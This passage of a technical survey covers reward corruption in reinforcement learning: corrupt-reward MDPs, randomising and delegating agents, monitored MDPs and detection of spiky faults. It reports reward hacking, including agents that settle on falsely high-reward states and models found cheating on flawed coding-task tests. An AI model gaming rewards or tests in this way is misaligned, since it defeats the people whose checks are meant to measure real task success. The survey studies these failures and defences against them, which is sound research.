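The CR agent knows that up to two readings may be wrong, but this helps only if it can also tell which ones. The swap leaves every reading unchanged, so the agent has to use its prior to choose the reading that best indicates a high true reward. This may be 1 for an agent that trusts the readings, or 0.9 for one that suspects perfect scores. Either way, the agent spends all its time in one room, and the class contains an environment where that room is one of the worst.

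A Bayesian could object that the agent did nothing wrong, since its choice was the best on average under its prior. Suppose the ten rooms show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the agent assigns a probability of 99 per cent to a correct sensor and 1 per cent to a swap of the first and tenth rooms. Staying in the tenth room has an expected regret of 0.009 per step. Dividing the time equally between the ninth and tenth rooms would reduce the regret per step from 0.9 to 0.5 if the rooms are swapped, but raise it from 0 to 0.05 if the sensor is correct. Whether dividing the time is worthwhile depends on how much one trusts the 1 per cent figure.

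Unlike Theorem 11, Theorem 16 is about two particular agents. Other policies do better in the same class. A robot that ignores its sensor and divides its time equally among the ten rooms earns at least

(0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1)/10 = 0.55

per step in every easy environment. Its regret is therefore at most 0.45, half that of the two Bayesian agents.

No policy can get its regret down to zero, though. The tenth room is worth 1 if the sensor is correct, and the first is worth 1 if the two rooms have swapped. The ninth room has the highest combined true reward in these two environments, 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. By the earlier formula for observationally equivalent environments, every policy loses at least ½(1 + 1 − 1.8) = 0.1 per step in one of them. The class is therefore not learnable, even though it is easy and at most two rooms in ten are corrupt.

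### Choosing at random among high readings

Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that picks a state at random from those whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, and stays there. If at most q of the n states are corrupt and δ = 1 − √(q/n), the agent's long-run regret per step is at most 1 − (1 − √(q/n))². This is about 0.06 when at most 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt. The bound also requires all three conditions for an easy environment.

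They tested this agent in a simulated 5×5 grid of tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, the empty tiles had 0.1, and walking into a wall gave 0. At each step the agent could move up, down, left or right, or stay put. The environment never reset, so an agent could stay on one tile forever.

Everitt and colleagues ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. Q-learning took a random action 10 per cent of the time. A second version, softmax Q-learning, chose actions at random but favoured those with higher estimated rewards. The randomising agent used thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The average true rewards, with standard deviations across runs for the randomising agent, were:

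| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.03 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Randomising, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 ± 0.35 | 0.59 ± 0.43 | 0.74 ± 0.35 |
| Randomising, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 ± 0.27 | 0.62 ± 0.42 | 0.67 ± 0.39 |
| Randomising, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 ± 0.18 | 0.50 ± 0.45 | 0.77 ± 0.32 |

With one goal tile, Q-learning observed an average reward of about 0.92, but its true average reward was about 0.009. It spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, and adding goal tiles did not change this. Softmax Q-learning did little better because, although it randomises over actions, it still spends most of its time on the corrupt tile.

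The randomising agent's results have a large spread because it draws a tile once and then stays there, so a run earns either about 0.9 per step or nothing. With two goal tiles, two of the three tiles above each threshold are good, which gives a predicted average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.42. With four goal tiles, the predicted average is 0.72 and the standard deviation is 0.36. The results fit both predictions well. An agent that drew a new tile from time to time would earn about the same on average with much less spread.

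The results with one goal tile do not match the agent's definition. Only the goal tile and the corrupt tile exceed any of the three thresholds, so the agent should pick the goal tile half the time and average 0.45 whichever threshold it uses. The result of 0.38 could be due to chance, but 0.13 and 0.05 are too low for that after 100 runs. The simulated agent probably differed from the definition. The conference version reports only the runs with four goal tiles, where randomising works best.

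The grid is also not an easy environment, since most tiles are worth only 0.1. This does not matter with four goal tiles and a threshold of 0.8, because five of the 25 tiles show a reward of at least 0.8, exactly the number required for the guarantee. The guaranteed average true reward is then at least 0.64. The experiment did not include a CR agent, so only the proof supports the more surprising half of Theorem 16.

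*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested a related method on three harder tasks with deliberately misleading rewards. The agents imitated only the human demonstrations with the highest observed reward. They earned more true reward than reinforcement learners in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations in only one task, a hopping robot, and only when they used the top 1 per cent. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than plain imitation. Carey also shows that the method's guarantee depends on a limit to how far the observed reward can *underestimate* the true one.

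### Justifying a value of q

The designer needs evidence other than the readings to determine q, because readings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 are consistent with any number of corrupt rooms from zero to three.

Sometimes the designer knows what causes the fault. If only water can short-circuit the sensor, q is at most the number of wet rooms. But this designer also knows *which* rooms are suspect, which is far more useful than knowing how many there are. A count alone is most useful when faults have many unrelated causes. Later work on CRMDPs drops the count. For example, *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) looks for readings that stand out from those of neighbouring states.

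Another option is to audit a random sample of states by establishing their true rewards independently and comparing them with the readings. If all m sampled states are correct, the share of corrupt states is below roughly 3/m with 95 per cent confidence. Supporting a claim that at most 0.1 per cent are corrupt therefore takes about 3,000 checks that find no corrupt states. The sample has to cover the states the agent could reach, not just those it visits now, because further training may take it elsewhere.

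Recent audits of coding tasks, where automatic tests decide the reward, measure the share of flawed tasks rather than the share of corrupt states. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public collections in which 25 to 28.5 per cent of tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites another in which leading models could cheat on 323 of 1,968 tasks. A state in a CRMDP would be a task together with a submitted program, and a flawed task may accept one wrong program in a million or most of them.

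*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that 2.3 per cent of a sample of rewarded attempts in an NVIDIA data set were wrong fixes. An agent that chose at random among such attempts would pick a wrong fix about that often, but an agent trained against the same tests may do so far more often, because training moves it towards whatever the tests reward.

Audits can miss errors too. In the same paper, a language model judged whether new tests blocked known wrong solutions. Running the code could settle 61 of its positive verdicts, and 30 of those were wrong. Human reviewers also miss errors. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes how three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 coding problems to select 500. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently, and still found flaws.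 Because of how these problems were chosen, the audit does not give an error rate for the whole set, but it does rule out q = 0.

Statisticians face a similar difficulty with contaminated data, since most robust methods need a tight upper limit on the share of bad data and practitioners rarely have one. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, give a general way to convert such methods into ones that work about as well without the limit. This does not carry over directly to corrupt states, because each state has its own true reward, whereas the good data points in ordinary estimation all carry information about the same quantity. Even for corrupted samples, *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* proves that some error can remain. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether a randomising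 agent could adjust its threshold as it learns.

If q is too low, the agent's guarantee no longer applies to its environment. In the three-room example, an agent that assumes q = 1 and mixes the first two rooms would lose at most 0.42 per step if that assumption were true. If two rooms are corrupt, it may lose 0.62 per step, because the first room may be worth 0 and the third 1.

The randomising agent is more sensitive. If its threshold is δ and the true share of corrupt states is f, the proof limits its regret to

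1 − δ[1 − f/(1 − δ)]

For two designers, one who assumes that 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt and one who assumes 1 per cent, this gives:

| True share of corrupt states | Limit on regret if the designer assumed 0.1% | Limit on regret if the designer assumed 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 0.5% | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 3% | 0.95 | 0.37 |

The first designer's threshold of about 0.97 may leave only 3 per cent of the states to choose from. If 3 per cent of all states are corrupt, they may make up nearly all of that group. The second designer's threshold of 0.9 leaves at least 10 per cent. Overestimating the share of corrupt states tenfold raises the limit from 0.06 to 0.11, while underestimating it tenfold raises the limit from 0.19 to 0.34. A designer in doubt should therefore choose the larger q.

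## Relying on trusted states, known rewards and advisers

A limit on the number of corrupt states does not identify which readings are wrong, but designers often have more specific knowledge. They may have tested the sensor in the kitchen, know what one task is worth, or be able to consult a person who would never walk into the shower. How much this helps depends on whether it provides information about the readings they do not trust.

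### Trusting the sensor or knowing the reward

In a **safe state**, the designers know that the observed reward equals the true reward, so the agent can learn the true reward by observing it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of the lab where the designers built the robot, since they can make practically certain that nothing corrupts the signal there. In a **calibration state**, the designers and the agent know the true reward in advance, so the agent can test the sensor by comparing the observed reward with the true one.

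A class in which the sensor is either honest everywhere or reversed everywhere is enough to make every agent fail. But if the household knows that baking is truly worth 0.75, the robot can bake once to find out which kind of sensor it has. A reading of 0.75 means the sensor is honest, and 0.25 means it is reversed. The robot can then work out the true reward of every other room, and its regret per step goes to zero. Any known value except 0.5 would work, because 0.5 looks the same under both hypotheses.

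Now suppose the household does not know what baking is worth but knows that the sensor is accurate in the kitchen. Two hypotheses remain: the sensor is accurate everywhere, or it is reversed in every room but the kitchen. The kitchen reading is the same under both, so the robot learns what baking is worth but not which hypothesis is true. A shower reading of 1 may still mean a true reward of 1 or 0.

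The known reward was enough only because, in this class, any fault affects every room in the same way. If each room can distort the reward differently, a correct reading in the kitchen is no evidence about the shower. Even for the kitchen, one calibration reading fixes only one value of the corruption function, so a sensor stuck at 0.75 would pass the baking test. If the designers know both a room's true reward and that the sensor works there, they can predict the reading and learn nothing from it.

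Under the earlier learnability test, a check is useful if it distinguishes between environments that otherwise produce the same observations but have different best policies. Before adding a trusted state, a designer can therefore list the explanations that still conflict and see whether they predict different readings in that state.

### What one safe state is worth

A safe state is useful even if it reveals nothing about other states, because the agent can fall back on it. Suppose the safe state has a reward of 0.6 and the only other state could be worth anything from 0 to 1, with a reading that carries no information. The agent can move freely between them. The extreme values are the most damaging, so two cases are enough:

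| Policy | Regret per step if the other state is worth 0 | Regret per step if it is worth 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the safe state | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Always in the other state | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 40 per cent of the time in the other state | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

If p is the share of time spent in the other state, the two regrets are 0.6p and 0.4(1 − p). The larger regret is minimized when the two are equal, which gives p = 0.4.

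For a safe reward of v, the same calculation gives p = 1 − v and an unavoidable loss of v(1 − v) per step. This matches the loss of 0.1875 per step for the robot that was certain of 0.75 for baking. The loss is at most 0.25, compared with 0.5 when both states are open to any corruption. It is zero only if the safe reward is 0 or 1, because then one state is certain to be at least as good as the other. Everitt and colleagues avoid assuming high rewards in safe states because that would make the problem too easy.

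Dividing the time stops being worthwhile when there are many unknown states. Suppose the safe room is worth 0.6 and nine other rooms are unknown. If only one of the nine is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, a robot that spends a share p of its time among them, equally divided, loses

1 − 0.6(1 − p) − p/9 ≈ 0.4 + 0.49p

Spending any time outside the safe room increases the worst-case loss. Favouring some of the nine other rooms does not help, since the good room may be one that the robot neglects. The robot should stay in the safe room, where its worst-case loss is 0.4 per step. That is much lower than the 0.9 it would face if it could trust none of the ten rooms, but the class is no more learnable than before.

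### When trust spreads to other states

A safe state is far more useful if the agent can learn about other states while it is there. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it can't. The robot learns about the shower's reward only in the shower, where the sensor short-circuits, so nothing contradicts the reading. Everitt and colleagues call such states self-observing.

They then consider *decoupled* feedback. In state s, the agent sees a randomly chosen state s′ and an observed reward for it, written R̂_s(s′), which is blank if the reward of s′ is not observable from s. For example, a robot in the kitchen might ask a person there what showering is worth. The key assumption is that corruption depends on the state the agent is in, not on the state whose reward it observes. Every reward the agent sees from s is therefore correct if s is not corrupt, but any of them may be wrong if it is. As before,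 at most q of the states not known to be safe are corrupt.

Theorem 19 gives a condition under which the agent can learn the true reward of every state in a finite expected time. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and for each state s′, at least one of the following must hold:

- the agent can observe the reward of s′ from a safe state
- the agent can observe it from more than 2q states

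If there is a safe state, the agent believes what it sees there. Otherwise it takes a majority vote. Suppose q = 2 and five rooms give a reward for the shower. At most two of the rooms are corrupt, so at least three give the true value, and they outnumber the others even if both corrupt rooms give the same false value. With only four rooms, the vote could tie two to two.

In an ordinary CRMDP, the agent can observe each state only from that state, so each state has one observer. One is more than 2q only when q = 0. Unless every state is safe, the condition therefore requires that there be no corruption.

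The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose there are two states, rewards are 0 or 1, and q = 1. From each state, the agent observes a reward of 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. Each reward is observed from only two states, which is not more than 2q. Yet the agent can be sure that both values are right, because if either were wrong, both states would have to be corrupt. In the earlier version of this example, without decoupled feedback, the agent could rule out only the possibility that the true rewards were (1, 0).

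The agreement in this example is partly luck. If the first state had reported (0, 1) and the second (1, 0), either could be corrupt, and the agent could do no better than divide its time and risk losing 0.5 per step. In general, any value that more than q states report is correct, since at least one of those states is not corrupt. If more than 2q states observe the same reward, the true value always gets more than q reports. With 2q or fewer, whether it does depends on what the states report.

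Everitt and colleagues add that an agent can manage with slightly fewer observations if it identifies and ignores corrupt states. Suppose again that q = 2 and that one of five rooms is outvoted on the value of the shower. That room must be corrupt, so at most one other room is corrupt. If only four rooms give a value for the bedroom, including the outvoted room, the agent can ignore that room and take the majority value from the other three.

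The time this takes is finite but the proven limit on it is loose. For an agent that moves at random, the limit on the expected number of steps is

4 D |A|^(2D) |S|³

where D is the longest expected time needed to get from one state to another by the best route, and |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. For ten rooms that are all one step apart, this comes to 400,000 steps. If every room gives information about every other, there are 100 pairs of a location and a reported room, and the agent sees a random pair at each step. On average it has then seen them all after about 519 steps.

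Under the same condition, Everitt and colleagues prove in Theorem 20 that regret per step goes to zero for the CR agent, which treats rewards as evidence. The same agent can lose almost everything when it sees only the reward of its current state. The result holds because another policy, which first learns the true rewards and then applies a standard learning algorithm, achieves vanishing regret in every environment. The CR agent maximises expected true reward under its prior, so it does at least as well as that policy on average. Since the prior gives every environment positive probability, the CR agent's regret per step must also go to zero in each one.

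The majority argument assumes that errors depend on where the robot is. If the robot asks the same person in every room, and that person is wrong about showers, the answers all agree but are false. Every room is then corrupt in the model, so q would have to be as large as the number of rooms. Everitt and colleagues intend this assumption for sensory faults and suggest analysing mistaken or irrational judgements differently.

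### Handing decisions to an adviser

An adviser can supply the missing information by acting rather than by reporting rewards. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017), Vanessa Kosoy studies an agent that can act itself or let an adviser take the next action and observe what the adviser does. The agent observes rewards in the usual way, and the environment never resets.

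An agent that learns by trial and error may do something it can never undo, like the robot whose doors lock behind it. Kosoy calls an action catastrophic if its cost remains a substantial share of the total reward however patient the agent is. The adviser has to meet two requirements:

- never take a catastrophic action
- choose a nearly optimal action with at least some positive probability

The adviser may otherwise be mediocre. An earlier version of the work, in which only the adviser saw the rewards, required the adviser's most likely action to be the best one.

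The agent picks one of its hypotheses about the environment at random, according to their current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while before picking again. It takes that policy's action only if it has enough evidence that the adviser might take it. Otherwise it delegates to the adviser and learns from the adviser's choice. Kosoy proves that the expected number of delegations stays small and that the class is learnable, even with countably many hypotheses.

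The result extends to corrupt states, where neither the reward signal nor the adviser is reliable. This extension also assumes that no action the adviser takes in an uncorrupted state leads to a corrupt one. Together with the requirement about nearly optimal actions, this means the agent must be able to do nearly as well as possible without ever entering a corrupt state.

The two houses from the beginning show how this gets around the no-free-lunch theorem. The robot could not tell them apart from the readings, but it can learn which house it is in by watching where the adviser goes, so the adviser doesn't have to explain anything or assign the shower a reward. If the shower is worthless, its reading of 1 is false and the adviser never goes there. If the adviser would go to a valuable shower at least one time in ten, a single visit proves that the reading is correct. If the adviser stays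 away 44 times in a row, the odds that the shower is valuable fall by a factor of about 100, since 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.01.

All of this requires that the adviser can avoid corrupt states. Kosoy calls this requirement unrealistic for people in the real world. It also makes the model unsuitable for studying how AI might prevent catastrophes, since the adviser must already be able to avoid all of them.

One proof discards states that the agent can never reach from its starting point, which doesn't affect the result. A reader of the post suspected that this step limits the result to environments where the agent can always return to earlier states, but this seems to be a misunderstanding. The agent can reach a room whose door locks behind it, so the proof still includes that room.

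In 2019, Kosoy and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, discussed online whether the approach addresses reward hacking. Shah pointed out that the basic version maximises a fixed reward function and cannot learn a better one. Shah thought the guarantee would be little progress if it held only because the adviser never entered states where reward hacking could occur.

Kosoy answered that the version for corrupt states handles the problem with a small change to the algorithm. The change replaces the corrupt states in each hypothesis with a single inescapable state worth 0, so the agent avoids them like any other trap. Kosoy asked whether an agent should explore a state in which someone has scrambled a person's brain to make them give high rewards. Shah agreed that it should not.

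Shah still worried about dangers that the adviser does not recognise. For example, an agent that wants paperclips might build a complicated gadget that the adviser does not realise is a self-replicating robot. Kosoy replied that a sensible adviser would not build something they did not understand, so the agent could not do so either. For more ambitious plans, the adviser could first write out the reasoning in a diary, and the agent would have to justify its own plans in the same way. Kosoy did not think this would be enough to prevent manipulation. When Shah asked whether the method was safer than having a person review every action, or only cheaper, Kosoy said that the current version was more or less just cheaper.

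That answer describes the formal result well. The adviser's choices contain the information that the reward signal lacks, and the algorithm reduces how often the agent must ask for them. If the adviser would walk into the shower, the agent may do so too. Kosoy also granted that real corruption comes in degrees and that real advisers avoid only most of it. The theorem does not cover such cases.

### Rewards that may be missing but not false

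Sometimes the agent receives no reward reading at all. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors around the home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it receives no penalty, but the spill is just as unwelcome. A robot that treated missing feedback as neutral might learn to spill water only where nobody would notice.

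Their model, the monitored MDP, consists of an ordinary environment and a *monitor*, a separate process with its own states, actions and rewards. The environment generates a true reward at every step, and the monitor determines whether the agent sees it. The agent may be able to influence this by asking the owner, pressing a button or moving closer to a sensor. The agent aims to maximise the sum of the true rewards and the monitor's own rewards, which are often negative to penalise observation.

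Under the best policy, the agent may therefore earn rewards that it never sees. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can press a button to switch monitoring on, but incurs a penalty for doing so. Once it knows where the reward is, it does best to go straight there with monitoring off.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling compared three ways for an agent to handle unseen rewards. Their plant-watering robot could ask for monitoring at a penalty of 0.2 per step. When it counted every unseen reward as 0, it never stopped asking. When it learned only from steps with a visible reward, it kept asking whenever it watered a plant. When it first learned to predict the rewards, it soon stopped asking and came close to the best possible result.

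Whether an agent can find a best policy depends on which rewards stay hidden. The terms solvable, unsolvable and hopeless, introduced earlier, come from Parisi and colleagues. The table gives an example of each for three freely accessible rooms with rewards between 0 and 1, where monitoring costs nothing:

| Kitchen | Hall | Shower | Type | Unavoidable loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | always blank | Solvable | 0 |
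| 0.6 | 0.1 | always blank | Unsolvable | 0.24 |
| always blank | always blank | always blank | Hopeless | 0.67 |

The labels are a poor guide to how large the loss is. Without the hall, the problem with a kitchen worth 0.6 would count as hopeless, because the shower might also be worth 0.6 and every policy would then be optimal. The unavoidable loss would still be 0.24. Usage also varies, and Kazemipour and colleagues call a problem unsolvable if any reward is never observable, which would include the house where the kitchen is worth 1.

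Positive results for monitored MDPs generally assume that the monitor is *truthful*: it shows either the true reward or a blank. The definition by Parisi and colleagues also allows a monitor that alters the reward. If the monitor's state records which room the robot is in, such a monitor can change rewards in the same way as a corruption function, and the difficulties of Theorem 11 apply again. Mohammedalamen and Bowling leave untruthful rewards to future work.

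### Being pessimistic about what stays hidden

When an agent does not see a reward, it has to decide whether to keep trying to see it or give up. Exploration methods usually assume that anything unfamiliar may be good, so the agent seeks it out until it learns otherwise. If the reward can never be seen, the agent keeps going back. An agent that assumes the worst from the start, however, may never discover rewards that it could have seen with a little effort.

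Kazemipour and colleagues combine the two attitudes by dividing training into two kinds of episode. In "optimize" episodes, the agent is optimistic about rewards it has seen only a few times, but assigns the lowest possible value to any reward it has never seen. In "observe" episodes, it ignores the task and tries to see rewards it has not yet seen.

The incentive to try again shrinks with every failure. After n failed attempts to see a reward, the agent uses the highest chance of success that is still plausible,

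1 − e^(−β/n)

where β sets how cautious it is about giving up. With β = 3, which corresponds to 95 per cent confidence, this is 26 per cent after ten failures and 3 per cent after a hundred.

Their main theorem compares the agent with the policy that has the best worst-case return. With high probability, the agent's policy is within ε of that standard at all but a limited number of steps. Up to logarithmic factors, this number is at most on the order of

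|S| |A| H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ)

Here H is the maximum length of an episode, γ is the discount factor, and ρ is the smallest chance of seeing any observable reward. If the monitor works half as often, the limit doubles. Kazemipour and colleagues show in a simpler setting that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable. The limit is far too large to be useful in practice, because with γ = 0.99 the factor (1 − γ)⁻⁵ alone is ten billion. In their experiments, they tuned the parameters by hand.

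One of those experiments used a small grid with gold worth 0.1, a treasure worth 1 and a snake worth −10. Some cells had a true reward of −10 that the agent could never see. To see other rewards, it had to switch on a monitor, which reduced its reward by 0.2 per step. The agent learned to go to the treasure and avoid the hidden cells, even when the monitor worked only 5 per cent of the time. Given a correct model of the monitor in advance, it needed about 30 per cent fewer steps. The earlier algorithm from *Beyond Optimism* kept visiting the hidden cells. The new algorithm did better in 43 of 48 test problems and about equally well in the other five.

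The grid favors a pessimistic algorithm, since the hidden cells did have the lowest possible reward. The comparison also depends partly on initial reward estimates. Kazemipour and colleagues note that the earlier algorithm would eventually learn to avoid hidden cells too if its estimates started out pessimistic.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling tried a milder form of caution. In one of their simulations, cacti grew only in the unmonitored half of the room, and the robot watered them about as often as ordinary plants, incurring an unseen penalty of 1 each time. In a later simulation with other unfamiliar plants, they trained 500 reward models and chose policies that did well according to the more pessimistic ones. The robot then watered ordinary plants slightly more than before, but watered the unfamiliar plant it had previously watered most only about a fifth as much. The method works only to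 the extent that the models' predictions differ for situations outside their training data.

### Why a blank is easier to handle than a false number

A truthful monitor shows the agent only correct rewards, as in a safe state, and leaves a blank where the agent does not know the reward. If the sensor may be corrupt, one false reward gives the agent reason to doubt all the others.

In the example of three rooms that showed 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the unavoidable loss is 0.42 per step if any one of the readings might be false. The loss is smaller if the faulty reading is blank instead, because the agent can then see which reward is unknown. If the first room's reading is blank, the agent knows that the second room is worth 0.8, and the formula for a safe state gives a loss of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If either of the other readings is blank, the agent can rely on 0.9 and loses at most 0.09.

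When the reward is blank, the agent can also try to observe it by switching on a monitor, waiting for the owner or returning later, and it can tell when it has succeeded. A robot that reads a reward of 1 in the shower has no sign that it should try any of this, and it will read 1 again if it returns.

This advantage disappears if the agent already knows which readings carry no information. In the two original houses, the robot knew that the shower sensor was stuck at 1. Replacing that reading with a blank would leave the unavoidable loss at 0.25 per step, because the robot would still not know the shower's true reward. But when designers cannot list the faults in advance, a sensor that cuts out when it gets wet is much better than one that shows the maximum.

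The agent cannot confirm from the readings alone that a monitor is accurate. If every true reward function is possible, a monitor that always shows 0 gives the same readings as an accurate one in a house where the true reward is always 0.

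## Using known structure in the corruption

Trusted states and advisers supply correct information from outside the doubtful readings. A designer may also know something about the errors themselves, for example that they are small, leave the order of the rooms unchanged, stand out from their surroundings, or occur only some of the time. Such knowledge rules out most reversed environments, but the agent can still face a substantial loss if environments with different best policies remain in the class.

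### Errors that are small everywhere

Suppose the observed and true reward never differ by more than ε in any state. An agent that simply maximises observed reward then loses at most 2ε per step. To see this, let π̂ be the policy with the highest average observed reward and π* the policy with the highest average true reward:

1. The true reward of π̂ is at least its observed reward minus ε, since no reading is too high by more than ε.
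2. The observed reward of π̂ is at least that of π*, since π̂ maximises observed reward.
3. The observed reward of π* is at least its true reward minus ε, since no reading is too low by more than ε.

Together, these steps give

true(π̂) ≥ observed(π̂) − ε ≥ observed(π*) − ε ≥ true(π*) − 2ε

An ordinary learning algorithm whose average observed reward approaches the maximum therefore has the same guarantee in the long run.

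More cautious policies can do only slightly better. Suppose ten freely accessible rooms all show a reward of 0.5 and ε is 0.1, so one room may be worth 0.6 and the others 0.4. A robot that settles in one room may lose 0.2 per step, while a robot that divides its time equally loses 0.18. With n rooms, the unavoidable loss is 2ε(1 − 1/n). For ε = 0.5, this equals the loss of 1 − 1/n from the no-free-lunch theorem, because a reading of 0.5 is then compatible with any true reward.

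A small ε also rules out most reversed environments. In a reversed pair, both Ṙ(s) and 1 − Ṙ(s) must lie within ε of the same reading, which is possible only if every true reward is within ε of 0.5.

The proof gives a better bound if the errors are biased in one direction. If the observed reward minus the true reward always lies between l and h, the loss is at most h − l. A sensor that adds 0.3 in every state therefore causes no loss.

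*Correlated Proxies* (2024), a paper on defining reward hacking, notes that research on robust MDPs has used such a uniform limit on the error. But the limit has to hold even in the worst state the agent can reach. The errors in the shower and boat race examples exceed any small limit, which is why Everitt and colleagues rejected the assumption. In the shower example, ε would have to be 1, which gives a useless bound of 2 per step, since no agent can lose more than 1 per step.

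A low average error does not help. If a sensor is correct in 990 rooms and off by 1 in each of the other ten, its average error is only 0.01, but an agent that looks for the highest reading may well end up in one of those ten.

An error can also be small relative to the rewards but large relative to the differences between policies. In the cycle of three states from Van Roy's lecture notes, suppose the goal has a reward of 100. The stepping stone has a true reward of −1 and an observed reward of 5, an error of 6 on a scale of about 100. If a full cycle takes 25 steps on average, it earns a true reward of 99/25, or about 4 per step. Its observed reward is 105/25 = 4.2 per step, less than the 5 per step for staying on the stepping stone. The agent therefore stays there and loses about 5 per step in true reward compared with completing the cycle. This loss is within the bound of 12, but it is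 the largest loss possible in this example.

### Distortions that keep the order

A sensor may exaggerate or compress differences without reversing them. Suppose that states with higher true rewards always have higher readings, and that equally good states have equal readings. The state with the highest reading is then the best state. If the agent can reach that state and stay there, it has no regret in the long run, even if it never learns any state's true reward. The assumption also excludes reversed environments, except when all states are equally good, because reversing the true rewards reverses their order.

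The order has to hold between states. This isn't guaranteed just because each room's sensor reports a higher number when the true reward is higher. If the shower sensor turns a true reward r into 0.9 + 0.1r, a shower with a true reward of 0 reads 0.9 and looks better than a kitchen correctly read as 0.5.

Even a correct order may not be enough if the agent cannot stay in the best state. Suppose a workshop is worth 1, but after each step there the robot has to spend a step in the hall, which is worth 0. It could instead stay in the kitchen, which is worth 0.4. The sensor shows the square root of the true reward:

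| Behaviour | Average true reward | Average observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| Alternate between workshop and hall | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The sensor ranks the three rooms correctly, but a robot that maximises observed reward stays in the kitchen and loses 0.1 per step. If the designers know that the sensor takes square roots, the robot can square each reading and avoid this loss. If they know only that the order and the readings of 0 and 1 are correct, the kitchen's true reward could be anything strictly between 0 and 1. The unavoidable loss then comes arbitrarily close to 0.25 per step, which was the loss in the two-house example at the beginning.

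Adding up rewards can cause the same kind of mistake. In an example from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3, but the proxy gives 1 for each room. The proxy never ranks a worse room above a better one, yet it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, even though the kitchen is worth more than the other two combined. This conflict would not arise if the kitchen were worth 2. A distortion is guaranteed to preserve the order of all such mixtures and sums only if it multiplies every reward by the same positive number (adding a constant is also harmless when comparing averages).

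Comparisons made by people can have this weakness. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that, given unlimited data, most of the kinds of feedback it examines reveal enough about a reward function to find an optimal policy in the same environment. Error-free comparisons between pairs of behaviours are an exception, because they reveal only an order, which is not enough when outcomes are random.

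One remedy is to ask people which gambles they prefer. If a person prefers an even chance of the workshop (reward 1) or nothing (reward 0) to the kitchen (reward 0.4) for certain, their choice shows that the kitchen is worth less than half as much as the workshop. Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences over all such gambles determine the reward function up to positive scaling, changes to rewards the agent can never reach, and other changes that leave all these preferences the same.

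Surprisingly, mistakes can also supply the missing information. In a common model of human error, a person prefers the better of two options with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

where Δ is the difference in reward and β measures how reliable the person is. With β = 2, the person prefers the kitchen to the hall 69 per cent of the time and the workshop to the kitchen 77 per cent of the time. The logarithms of the odds are 0.8 and 1.2, which puts the kitchen 40 per cent of the way from the hall to the workshop. An error-free person would choose the better room every time and reveal only the order. But the calculation depends on this exact form of error, and Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of mistake do not reveal such differences.

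### A smooth reward with isolated faults

In the house with 1,024 rooms, a preference for simplicity could not determine whether the exceptional shower reading came from the reward or from the sensor. A designer can settle the question by assuming that the true reward changes only gradually from one state to the next, so that a sudden jump must be a fault. Mancuso and colleagues make this assumption precise with a *spiky CRMDP*. The designer supplies a distance d(x, y) between any two states, and three conditions must hold:

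- At least one state is uncorrupted.
- The true rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between them: |Ṙ(x) − Ṙ(y)| ≤ d(x, y).
- Every corrupt state clashes with the uncorrupted states more than any uncorrupted state clashes with all states together.

Two states clash if their *readings* differ by more than the distance between them. One can measure how much a state clashes by counting the states it clashes with, or by adding up the amounts by which the differences exceed the distances. For the second measure, Mancuso and colleagues print a sum (in general, an integral) of

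min{0, |R̂(x) − R̂(y)| − d(x, y)}

This must be a misprint for "max". With "min", every clash would count as 0 and every pair without a clash would count as 0 or less, but their definition requires a measure that is never negative.

The detection algorithm sorts all states by how much they clash, starting with the worst. It goes down the list and marks each state as corrupt until it reaches one that no longer clashes with any unmarked state. The third condition puts all corrupt states at the top of the list. Once the algorithm has marked them, only correct readings remain, and these do not clash because the true reward is smooth.

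One of their test environments, called Corners, is a grid with the goal in the top left and the starting cell in the bottom right. The true reward falls from 10 at the goal to 6 at the far edges. Two corners show 11 instead of 6 (true rewards in brackets):

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 11 (6) |
| Row 2 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
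| Row 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
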